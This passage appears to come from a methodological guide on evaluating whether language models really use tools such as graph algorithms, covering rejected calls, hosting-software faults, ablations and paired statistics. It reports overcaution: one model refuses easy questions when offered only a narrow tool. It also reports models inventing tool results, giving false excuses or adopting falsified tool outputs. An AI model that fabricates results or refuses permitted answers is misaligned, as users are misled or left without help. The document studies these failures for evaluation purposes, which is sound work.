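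A model can gain almost nothing because it had little trouble with the merged schema, as with Qwen3.5-27B, or because it failed every task, as with Gemma-4-12B. Gemma usually looped until it reached the turn limit without completing an action.

The paper's main text describes the comparison as a rerun, but its appendix describes scoring the same episodes twice. If it was a rerun, some of the gain could come from what the models did after a call was accepted, but that would hardly explain a gain of 69 points.

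Rejecting a call can even help, because the model receives the error and can try again. On another schema, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher when the software rejected its invalid calls than when it executed them. But models often repeat the mistake. Under the merged schema, the software still rejected 66% of Qwen3-4B's calls, typically because the model kept using the old tool names. Forcing only the first call to fit the schema raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success from 7% to 74% but lowered the newer Qwen3.5-4B's by 12 points.

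Liu and colleagues label a failed episode "rejected and stuck" if the model completed too few actions and the software rejected at least one call. If the software rejected none, they label it "under-execution". Graph evaluators need to make the same distinction, which requires the validation record. When three language models labelled 150 failed episodes without that record, none chose "rejected and stuck" or the label for broken multi-step transactions. The original rules had given 45 of the 150 episodes one of those two labels.

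In further tests on existing benchmarks, Liu and colleagues' software dropped invalid calls without sending an error. If no valid call remained, the turn ended as ordinary text. The model would then seem to have skipped the tool if a benchmark received only that text.

### Calls that models describe but never issue

Asking a model to think before it acts can stop it from calling tools. In one When2Tool experiment, Sun and colleagues told models to reason about whether they needed a tool before using one. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%. The models wrote that they intended to call a tool but did not produce a valid call, so their call counts fell almost to zero.

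The models' text suggests that their reasoning still favored using tools, although the counts alone could give the opposite impression. When Sun and colleagues instead forced the reply to begin in the format of a tool call, they could again control how often the Llama models used tools, so the format seems to have been much of the problem.

An episode counts as a skipped tool if the model writes a sentence such as "I will now run the matching tool" but produces no structured request. Marking these episodes is still useful, because a model that writes that it will call a tool and then doesn't probably needs a different fix from one that never mentions it. If broken JSON follows the sentence, the episode contains a rejected call.

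Requirements for the final answer can also suppress calls. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), every open-weight model called its tools in all sessions when tools were the only special feature enabled, but none made a valid call when the output also had to follow a fixed schema. GPT-5.4-mini was unaffected. Evaluators often want answers in a form like `{"connected": false}` so that a program can score them, and they should check that this requirement hasn't stopped the model from calling its tools.

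### Failures in the software around the model

Sometimes the model never receives the question. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) ran small models with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. For Phi-3 and Gemma-3, Ollama returned an error whenever a request included tools. After retrying, the harness saved a generic error message as the model's response. A simple count would give both models a call rate of 0%, although neither had run.

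The same weights did run under another program, llama.cpp. With default settings, a third program, vLLM, rejected the request, while SGLang accepted it but returned the call as ordinary text. A call rate of exactly 0% is therefore a reason to check for a request error before drawing conclusions about the model. Similarly, *ToolFailBench* left Mistral-7B out of its main results because the parser may have contributed to the missing calls.

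Software can also damage a valid call on its way to the tool. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 426 shell commands that failed with a parsing error and found that 306 had been valid when the model wrote them. Most of those 306 had lost part of their text before reaching the tool, and the agent then received an error message that attributed the failure to its own text. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tells reviewers to treat a malformed call as misuse by the agent, because a tool that rejects bad input is working correctly. This rule is sensible only if the reviewer has compared what the tool received with what the model wrote.

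A badly written schema is a less likely explanation. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a public registry of Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool servers. The 195 that started and responded properly offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a fatal schema violation, so the true share of servers with such a violation is probably below about 1.5%.

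That figure covers only working servers that users install and run locally. Another 150 of the 400 servers failed to complete the opening exchange with the client, so their tools can't be called at all. A formally valid schema can still confuse a model, as Liu and colleagues' merged tools did.

### The same model with different hosts

Companies often run the same open-weight model on different software, which can change how often it calls tools and how many of its calls are valid. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a set of 4,000 requests to each company that hosts its Kimi K2 models. The table shows some of the November 2025 results for K2-0905.

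| Host or software | Calls attempted | Calls that passed the schema | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% |

The model attempted about as many calls on Together as on Moonshot AI's own service, but more than a quarter did not match the schema. On Groq it made fewer calls, and all of them passed. Nebius had both problems: the model attempted about half as many calls, and a substantial share were rejected. An evaluator who tested K2 only through Nebius could easily have blamed the model for skipping its tools.

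These hosts may have fixed their problems since then. But Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with its later K2.6 model, still describes differences between the company's service and other hosts as widespread. Evaluators should therefore report the host and software version along with the model's name.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how software can cause such a difference. In the first test, K2 produced only 218 valid calls with vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot AI's service. Only 30 calls had failed the schema, so nearly all the missing calls looked like decisions to answer without a tool. In fact, vLLM had left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, and the model was continuing the conversation as plain text. In some other cases, the parser discarded a usable call because its identifier was "search:2" and the parser expected a longer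 form.

After the fixes, valid calls rose to 1,007, but schema failures also rose, from 30 to 318. Some of the failures were calls to tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. The increase in failures was partly a sign of progress, because many more of the model's attempts were now reaching the schema check.

### What models do after a failure

Whether a model recovers from a failed call depends heavily on the error message. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on calls that failed because of a rate limit. The models recovered in an average of 6% of trials when the message ended with "Wait before retrying.", and in 88% when it included an instruction to wait a few seconds and the name of the tool to call again.

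The wording of an error message probably affects how a model responds to a rejected call, whether the cause is a rate limit or a schema error. "Invalid input" is much less helpful than "edges must be a list of pairs, such as [[1,2],[2,3]]". A low repair rate may therefore reflect a poor message more than a tendency to avoid the tool.

If the model doesn't repair the call, it may admit the failure or invent a result. Sethi and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only unusable tool replies. They call a failure signalled if the reply has an error status and unsignalled if the status is "ok". The middle column below illustrates their failures with made-up replies from a matching tool.

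| Type of failure | What a matching tool might return | Invented value or false excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | `{"status": "error"}` | 0.0% |
| Reply cut off | `{"status": "ok", "si` | 3.5% |
| Empty result | `{"status": "ok", "data": null}` | 8.1% |
| Needed field missing | `{"status": "ok", "vertices": 6}` | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date result | `{"status": "ok", "size": 2, "expired": true}` | 18.6% |
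| Corrupted value | `{"status": "ok", "size": #Zx!!}` | 23.3% |
| Redacted value | `{"status": "ok", "size": "[REDACTED]"}` | 45.3% |

Models did worst when useless content appeared in place of the answer. Repeating that content, such as "#Zx!!", as the answer counts here as an "invented value".

The prompt for these tests told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. When that instruction was removed, the share of replies with an invented value fell from 14.0% to 8.4%. Three other models also invented values less often without it. An evaluator who adds a similar instruction to discourage models from ignoring tool results may therefore encourage them to invent results.

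A rejected call should normally produce a signalled failure, so the 0.0% rate is encouraging. But Sethi and colleagues tested server errors and timeouts, not schema errors, and they asked for values that the model had no other way to find. When a prompt lists the edges of graph B, a model can honestly say that the tool failed and then work out the matching itself. This fallback answer is tool-free, but it is a fabrication only if the model says it came from the tool.

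### Counting 200 episodes

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 connectivity questions and sorts the episodes by what happened to the calls.

| What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The model never attempted a call | 90 |
| The first call executed | 80 |
| The harness rejected the first call, and the model repaired it | 12 |
| The harness rejected the first call, and no later call executed | 18 |

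The tool ran in 92 episodes and did not run in the other 108, but the model skipped it in only 90. An evaluator who logged only executed calls would therefore calculate a skip rate of 54% instead of the correct 45%. Logging only the outcome of the first call would increase the error, because 120 episodes, or 60%, would appear to have no successful call.

The model attempted a call in 110 episodes, and the harness rejected the first call in 30 of them (27%). The model repaired the call in 12 of those 30 episodes (40%). The other 18 contain fallback answers only if the model went on to answer the question.

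If the evaluator then writes a clearer error message and the model repairs 27 of the 30 rejected calls, the number of episodes without an executed call falls from 108 to 93, but the skip rate is still 45%. Even a perfect error message could add an executed call in only 18 episodes, because the model attempted no call in the other 90 and so never triggered the message.

Pooling turns across episodes can distort the rate of valid calls. When Tang and Zheng pooled all the turns from eight episodes of a small Qwen model, 85% contained a valid call, but the average of the eight per-episode rates was only 34%. One episode with 41 turns of repeated valid calls dominated the pooled figure.

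The result also has to reflect missing records. If the harness had saved no raw output for 20 of the 90 episodes without a recorded attempt, the parser could have lost calls in some of those 20. The evaluator could then say only that the model skipped the tool in 70 to 90 episodes, or 35% to 45% of the total.

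## Removing or changing the tool to see whether the answer depends on it

A transcript can show that a tool returned the right answer and that the model then gave the same answer, but the model might have given it without the tool. To find out, an evaluator has to change something about the tool and ask the question again, which researchers call an ablation. The evaluator can withhold the tool, require a call, put the graph where only the tool can reach it, disable one tool among several, or make the tool return a wrong result.

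### Withholding the tool

The simplest ablation compares a model's accuracy with and without access to the tool. The difference is the net effect of offering the tool, and it was large for most models given Python on MathConstraint. But the net effect combines the benefit of the tool's results with any harm from tool access, so a difference of zero doesn't prove that the model didn't use the tool.

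*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing et al., 2026) provides an example with Bridges, a puzzle closely related to graph connectivity. The board is a grid of numbered islands. The solver must join them with bridges so that each island has the number of bridges written on it, no bridges cross, and all the islands are connected. DeepSeek V3.2 attempted 50 hard puzzles with different sets of tools. None of the tools solves the puzzle or suggests a good move.

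| Tools on offer | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Place a bridge, redraw the board | 26% |
| The same, plus a state summary | 42% |
| The same, plus a list of legal moves | 44% |
| The same, plus the connected components | 48% |
| The same, plus possible links between components | 50% |
| Place a bridge and state summary only | 46% |

The state summary lists how many bridges each island has and how many it still needs. With this tool added, DeepSeek solved 42% of the puzzles, one puzzle more than with no tools. It did use its tools, redrawing the board about eight times per puzzle, but an evaluator who saw only the two scores might conclude that it had ignored them.

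DeepSeek solved 40% of the puzzles with no tools, but only 26% when it had just the tools for placing bridges and redrawing the board. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the drop to the overhead of working over many turns, in which the model placed bridges, backtracked, and filled its context with old boards. It redrew the board an average of 12.5 times per puzzle but couldn't reliably count the bridges in the drawing. This explanation is plausible, but the difference is only seven puzzles and could be partly or wholly due to chance.

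Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, divide the effect of tool access into three parts, which amounts to

net effect = gain from running the tool − cost of the prompt format − overhead of the calling protocol

They found that when questions contained distracting material, the gain from using a tool often failed to make up for the errors it introduced. If a matching tool corrects 12 answers out of 100 and the extra turns spoil 12 others, accuracy stays the same even though the model used the tool heavily.

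Withholding a tool can also mislead evaluators if the prompt still refers to it. In one *AgentAbstain* task, the instructions required the agent to verify that disaster-relief supplies were available, but the verification tool was missing. One model made up results without calling any tool. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both reported that the tool was unavailable, and Claude Opus 4.7 also offered the user three ways to proceed.

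### What happens when a tool is merely available

A tool can lower accuracy even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions in ten subject areas and paired each with a tool from the same area that couldn't answer it. For example, they asked for the capital of Australia while offering a tool that looks up data such as current populations. Across six models, accuracy fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it.

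| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool on offer | Trials with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Unnecessary calls may explain much of Llama's fall, but Flash-Lite lost 76 points while calling the tool in fewer than 8% of trials. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when it was given a weather tool. Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. A short instruction that tools are optional and don't restrict the model's general knowledge raised Flash-Lite to 64.4% and Llama to 83.6%. On questions that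 required a tool, however, the instruction reduced GPT-OSS 20B's call rate from 94.4% to 72.4%.

The tools in this study were deliberately unsuitable, so the effect is probably smaller when a connectivity question comes with a connectivity tool. A closer parallel would be asking a model that has only a matching tool whether graph B, the two separate triangles, is connected. The model might refuse, even though it could easily answer in text. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the model's answers in episodes where it made no call with its answers to the same questions in the no-tool run.

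### Requiring a call

Many harnesses can force a model to call a tool before it answers. Comparing this run with one in which the model can choose whether to call the tool shows how much worse the model does when it skips the tool. Wu and colleagues' search tests showed such a loss for Mistral.

A required call doesn't guarantee that the model uses the result. Sethi and colleagues forced calls that returned nothing usable. Under the standard prompt of CrewAI, an agent framework, 24.67% of replies contained an invented value or a false excuse, even though the log would show a call every time.

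*ToolGate* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the model gives its answer immediately before and after each tool call. When Qwen3-VL-30B was tested on questions about images, most calls left the answer unchanged. Calls that turned a wrong answer into a right one were about as common as calls that did the reverse. This method can identify which call changed an answer, but an unchanged answer doesn't mean the model ignored the result, which may have confirmed it. Giving an early answer could also make the model more likely to keep it.

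### Putting the graph behind the tool

If the prompt doesn't list the edges, the model has to call a tool to see them, as in the tool runs by Ghandi and colleagues. A correct answer with no call must then come from recall or a guess, and using a newly generated graph rules out recall. Withholding the edges is the cleanest way to prevent the model from working out the answer in text before its first call.

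If a tool returns a graph's edges, the model can still search them in its written reasoning and never call the connectivity algorithm. The evaluator therefore needs to count calls to the algorithm separately from calls that only fetch data.

Hiding the data also changes the task. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compares pasting a scientific simulation's output into the model's context with saving it to a file that the agent had to search. The agents computed the correct value about as often in both cases, but they gave it as their answer less often when the output was in a file. A lower score on a hidden graph may also come from trouble finding or handling the data. How often a model skips the tool on hidden graphs also does not tell evaluators how often it would skip the tool on graphs it can read in the prompt.

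*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* separates these failures with two checks that need no judge. A program searches all the tool results the agent received for the correct value, then checks whether the agent gave that value as its answer.

### Disabling one tool at a time

When a model has several tools, removing one can show whether its answers depended on that tool in particular. However, the model may get the same information from another tool.

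Hu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Draw2Think*, connected Gemini 3 Flash to GeoGebra, a geometry program, through 92 tools. Some construct objects such as lines and angles, and others measure them. On 379 problems, removing the measurement tools lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 92.1%. The number of problems whose final answer had no value explicitly traceable to GeoGebra rose from 7 to 256.

The tool calls suggest that the model did not work out the answers to as many as two thirds of the problems by reasoning alone.

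| Tool | Calls with every tool available | Calls without measurement tools |
|---|---|---|
| query_angle (removed) | 318 | 59 |
| add_angle | 11 | 288 |
| query_distance (removed) | 206 | 41 |
| add_distance | 9 | 171 |
| query_solve | 13 | 226 |

The add_angle tool draws an angle and also returns its size, so the model used it in place of query_angle. It likewise used add_distance in place of query_distance. In a finer classification by Hu and colleagues, the share of answers that used values returned by construction tools rose from 1.3% to 43.5%. Another 33.0% were answers that the model recovered after a tool had failed, and their source is less clear. The figure of 256 therefore counts the answers that lost an explicit link to a measurement, many of which still depended on GeoGebra. The remaining calls to the removed tools were presumably rejected.

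The same thing could easily happen with graphs. If an evaluator disables a connectivity tool but leaves a shortest-path tool, the model can call the remaining tool on vertices 1 and 4 of graph B, get the result that no path exists, and answer that the graph is disconnected. When two tools can replace each other, removing either one may not change the answer, even if the model always relies on one of them. The evaluator has to disable every tool that could be used to answer the question, including any code runner.

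A model can also use a tool often without benefiting from it. When Maniparambil and colleagues removed the redrawing tool but kept the state summary, DeepSeek's score rose from 42% to 46%. Hu and colleagues took away the tool for deleting objects and reran 86 problems on which Gemini had used it. Accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.2%, a net gain of one problem, and the model made 29% fewer calls.

### Returning a wrong result

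The most direct way to test whether a model's answer depends on the tool is to let the tool run and then replace its result with a false one. For example, an evaluator could change the matching tool's result for graph B from 2, the right answer, to 1. If the model then answers 1, it almost certainly got that number from the tool. A false result of 3 would be a worse choice, because a model could also get 3 by halving the number of vertices.

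Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models this way with three kinds of tool. The closest to a graph algorithm was a code runner for 300 arithmetic problems. After the model's program ran, the researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. They calculated two rates:

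- The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the model gave the false value as its answer, out of those in which the value appeared in a tool result.
- The override rate is the adoption rate on problems that the model had solved without the tool in at least two of three tries.

The average adoption rate was 35.5% and the average override rate was 33.5%, so being able to solve a problem alone did little to keep the models from adopting false tool outputs. Adoption ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. It was much lower when the same false output came from the user instead of the tool. In a smaller test with web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the false values.

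An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If the model still answers 2 after the tool returns 1, it may have ignored the result or checked it and rightly rejected it. Evaluators can often tell which from the transcript.

| What the transcript contains | What the unchanged answer means |
|---|---|
| No successful call | The model never saw the false result, so the test says nothing about how it treats results |
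| An answer of 2 before the call, and no later mention of the 1 | The result was probably unused |
| A remark that 1-2 and 4-5 share no vertex, so 1 must be wrong | The model checked the result and rejected it |
| A second call, or other code, that returned 2 | The model checked the result with a tool |
| Only the call, the false result and the answer 2 | The transcript can't settle it |

The evaluator should rule out the first case before calculating any rate. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the results of data-analysis tools while leaving the source tables unchanged. In their main tests of three GPT-based agents, an altered result reached the agent in 74% to 86% of runs. They calculated their measures of checking and adoption using only those runs.

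When a transcript doesn't show whether the model ignored the tool's result, the evaluator can compare many episodes with true and false results. If the model ignores the results, a false one shouldn't make it write more, call more tools or change its answer. Yang and colleagues found that models often made more calls after a false result, especially with the code runner, which suggests that they had detected a problem. Some wrote the correct value in their reasoning but still gave the user the false one, so even a model that adopts a false result may have detected the error.

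A remark that something looks wrong is only moderate evidence of checking. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) describes 1,920 trials with six models. Agents reported a problem 58.8% of the time after a plausible wrong value and 91.3% of the time after an explicit error, but also in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. A remark that identifies the specific mistake, such as two edges that share no vertex, is much stronger evidence.

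The evidence available to the model after it receives the false result also matters. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one agent later saw evidence against the false value. Tao and Yin altered only the first relevant result in their main tests, so an agent that simply tried again could get the true one. Ordinary retries helped even without an instruction to check. When they altered later results too, some agents checked and still adopted a wrong answer. A graph algorithm should give the same output every time, so the evaluator should return the same false result whenever the model submits the same graph. Otherwise, the contradiction will expose the fault.

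Evaluators can also have the tool return a correct but unusual witness, which the model has no reason to reject. Graph B has nine maximum matchings, each made of one edge from each of its two triangles. A model working alone would probably list 1-2 and 4-5. If the tool always returns 2-3 and 6-4 and the model lists that pair, it probably copied the result. Larger graphs have many more maximum matchings, which makes a coincidence less likely. This test doesn't work on yes-or-no questions, which have only one correct answer.

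### Following the tool too closely

Some models accept whatever a tool returns, which is the opposite fault to ignoring it. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, studied this with a graph neural network, a model that learns to predict properties of a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. Unlike a matching algorithm, it is often wrong. A Qwen2.5-7B agent had to assign a research paper in a citation network to one of 40 subject categories. It could read the paper's title and abstract and ask the graph neural network for a prediction.

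The agent gave the same answer as the network on 97.6% to 99.2% of papers, depending on how many of a paper's neighbours shared its subject. It repeated the answer it had given without the tool on only 17% to 37%. The prompt told the agent to consult its tools, so the high call rate is unsurprising, but it didn't tell the agent to accept the prediction. The agent could request a score that indicated when the network was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases it made only one call and never looked at the score.

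Following the network was usually better than answering alone. Where most neighbours shared the paper's subject, the network was right 71% of the time, compared with 42% for the agent without tools. But a simpler tool, which listed the neighbours' known subjects, raised the agent's accuracy on those papers to 81%. Choosing the best available answer for each paper would have given 93%, but that requires already knowing the right answers.

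Near-total deference to the network may be partly specific to Qwen. In an English version of the test, Qwen still agreed with the network 98% of the time, while Mistral-7B agreed 53% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 60%. Disagreeing didn't help those two models, which scored 32% and 36% while the network scored 49%. These are small models from 2024, so the result may not apply to current ones.

High agreement with a tool is evidence of deference only if the model would otherwise have answered differently. An evaluator can test for deference by making the tool return false results on questions the model reliably solves alone, which is how the override rate is measured.

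### A paired comparison of 200 questions

Most of these ablations produce two scores for the same questions, and the evaluator should compare the results question by question. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 200 graph questions once with a tool available and once without it.

| | Right without the tool | Wrong without the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the tool on offer | 134 | 36 | 170 |
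| Wrong with the tool on offer | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model scores 170/200, or 85%, with the tool on offer and 140/200, or 70%, without it. Only the 42 questions whose outcome changed contribute to this difference. If offering the tool had no effect, they should split roughly evenly, with about 21 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. If *b* questions are right only with the tool and *c* are right only without it, the statistic is

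χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (36 − 6)² / (36 + 6) = 900 / 42 ≈ 21.4

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 21.4 less than once in 100,000, so offering the tool almost certainly helped.

The 134 questions that the model got right both times don't enter the calculation, and they don't show how often it used the tool. A model that called the tool on all 134 would produce the same table as one that never called it and worked in text, so the evaluator needs the transcripts to tell them apart.

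The 36 questions are better evidence of tool use, but the model may have gotten some of them right by luck. A model that gets a question right half the time will often be right in one run and wrong in the other, whether or not it has a tool. Repeating the no-tool run shows how many answers change by chance. If six questions go from wrong to right between the two no-tool runs, perhaps six of the 36 did so by chance too.

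A tool can help on some kinds of problem and hurt on others while overall accuracy barely changes. In Hu and colleagues' results on 3,796 geometry problems, Gemini with GeoGebra solved 133 that it had failed alone and failed 128 that it had solved alone. Its accuracy rose only from 92.6% to 92.7%, and McNemar's statistic is about 0.1. But on one of the eight benchmarks, Gemini gained 40 correct answers with GeoGebra and lost 15 (a statistic of 11.4), and on another it gained 13 and lost 53 (24.2).

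### The cheapest check for each suspicion

The checks that need no new runs come first in this table. "Paired runs" means the same questions with one change to the tool.

| Suspicion | Cheapest check able to settle it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The model never tried the tool | Search the raw output | No attempted call in a complete record |
| The harness rejected or lost the call | Compare the raw output with the validation log | A call that the model wrote but that never ran |
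| The tool ran on the wrong graph | Compare the edges in the call with those in the question | A missing, added or altered edge |
| Another tool supplied the answer | List every successful call and its result | The answer in the result of a different tool or program |
| A score difference is only chance | Apply McNemar's test to existing paired runs | A statistic below 3.84 means that chance remains a reasonable explanation |
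| The model could have answered alone | Run the question several times with no tools | Consistently correct answers, with a witness where possible |
| The model is guessing from counts or degrees | Ask about pairs of graphs with equal degrees and different answers | The same answer for both graphs |
| The model remembers the published answer | Test fresh graphs of matched difficulty | A clear fall in no-tool accuracy |
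| Offering the tool spoils answers | Make paired runs with and without the tool | Questions that are repeatedly right only without it |
| The model skips the tool because it can read the graph | Make paired runs with the edges in the prompt and behind the tool | Skips that largely disappear when the edges are hidden |
| The model ignores what the tool returns | Return a correct but unusual witness | A different witness in the final answer |
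| The model accepts whatever the tool returns | Return false results on questions it reliably solves alone | The false value in the final answer |
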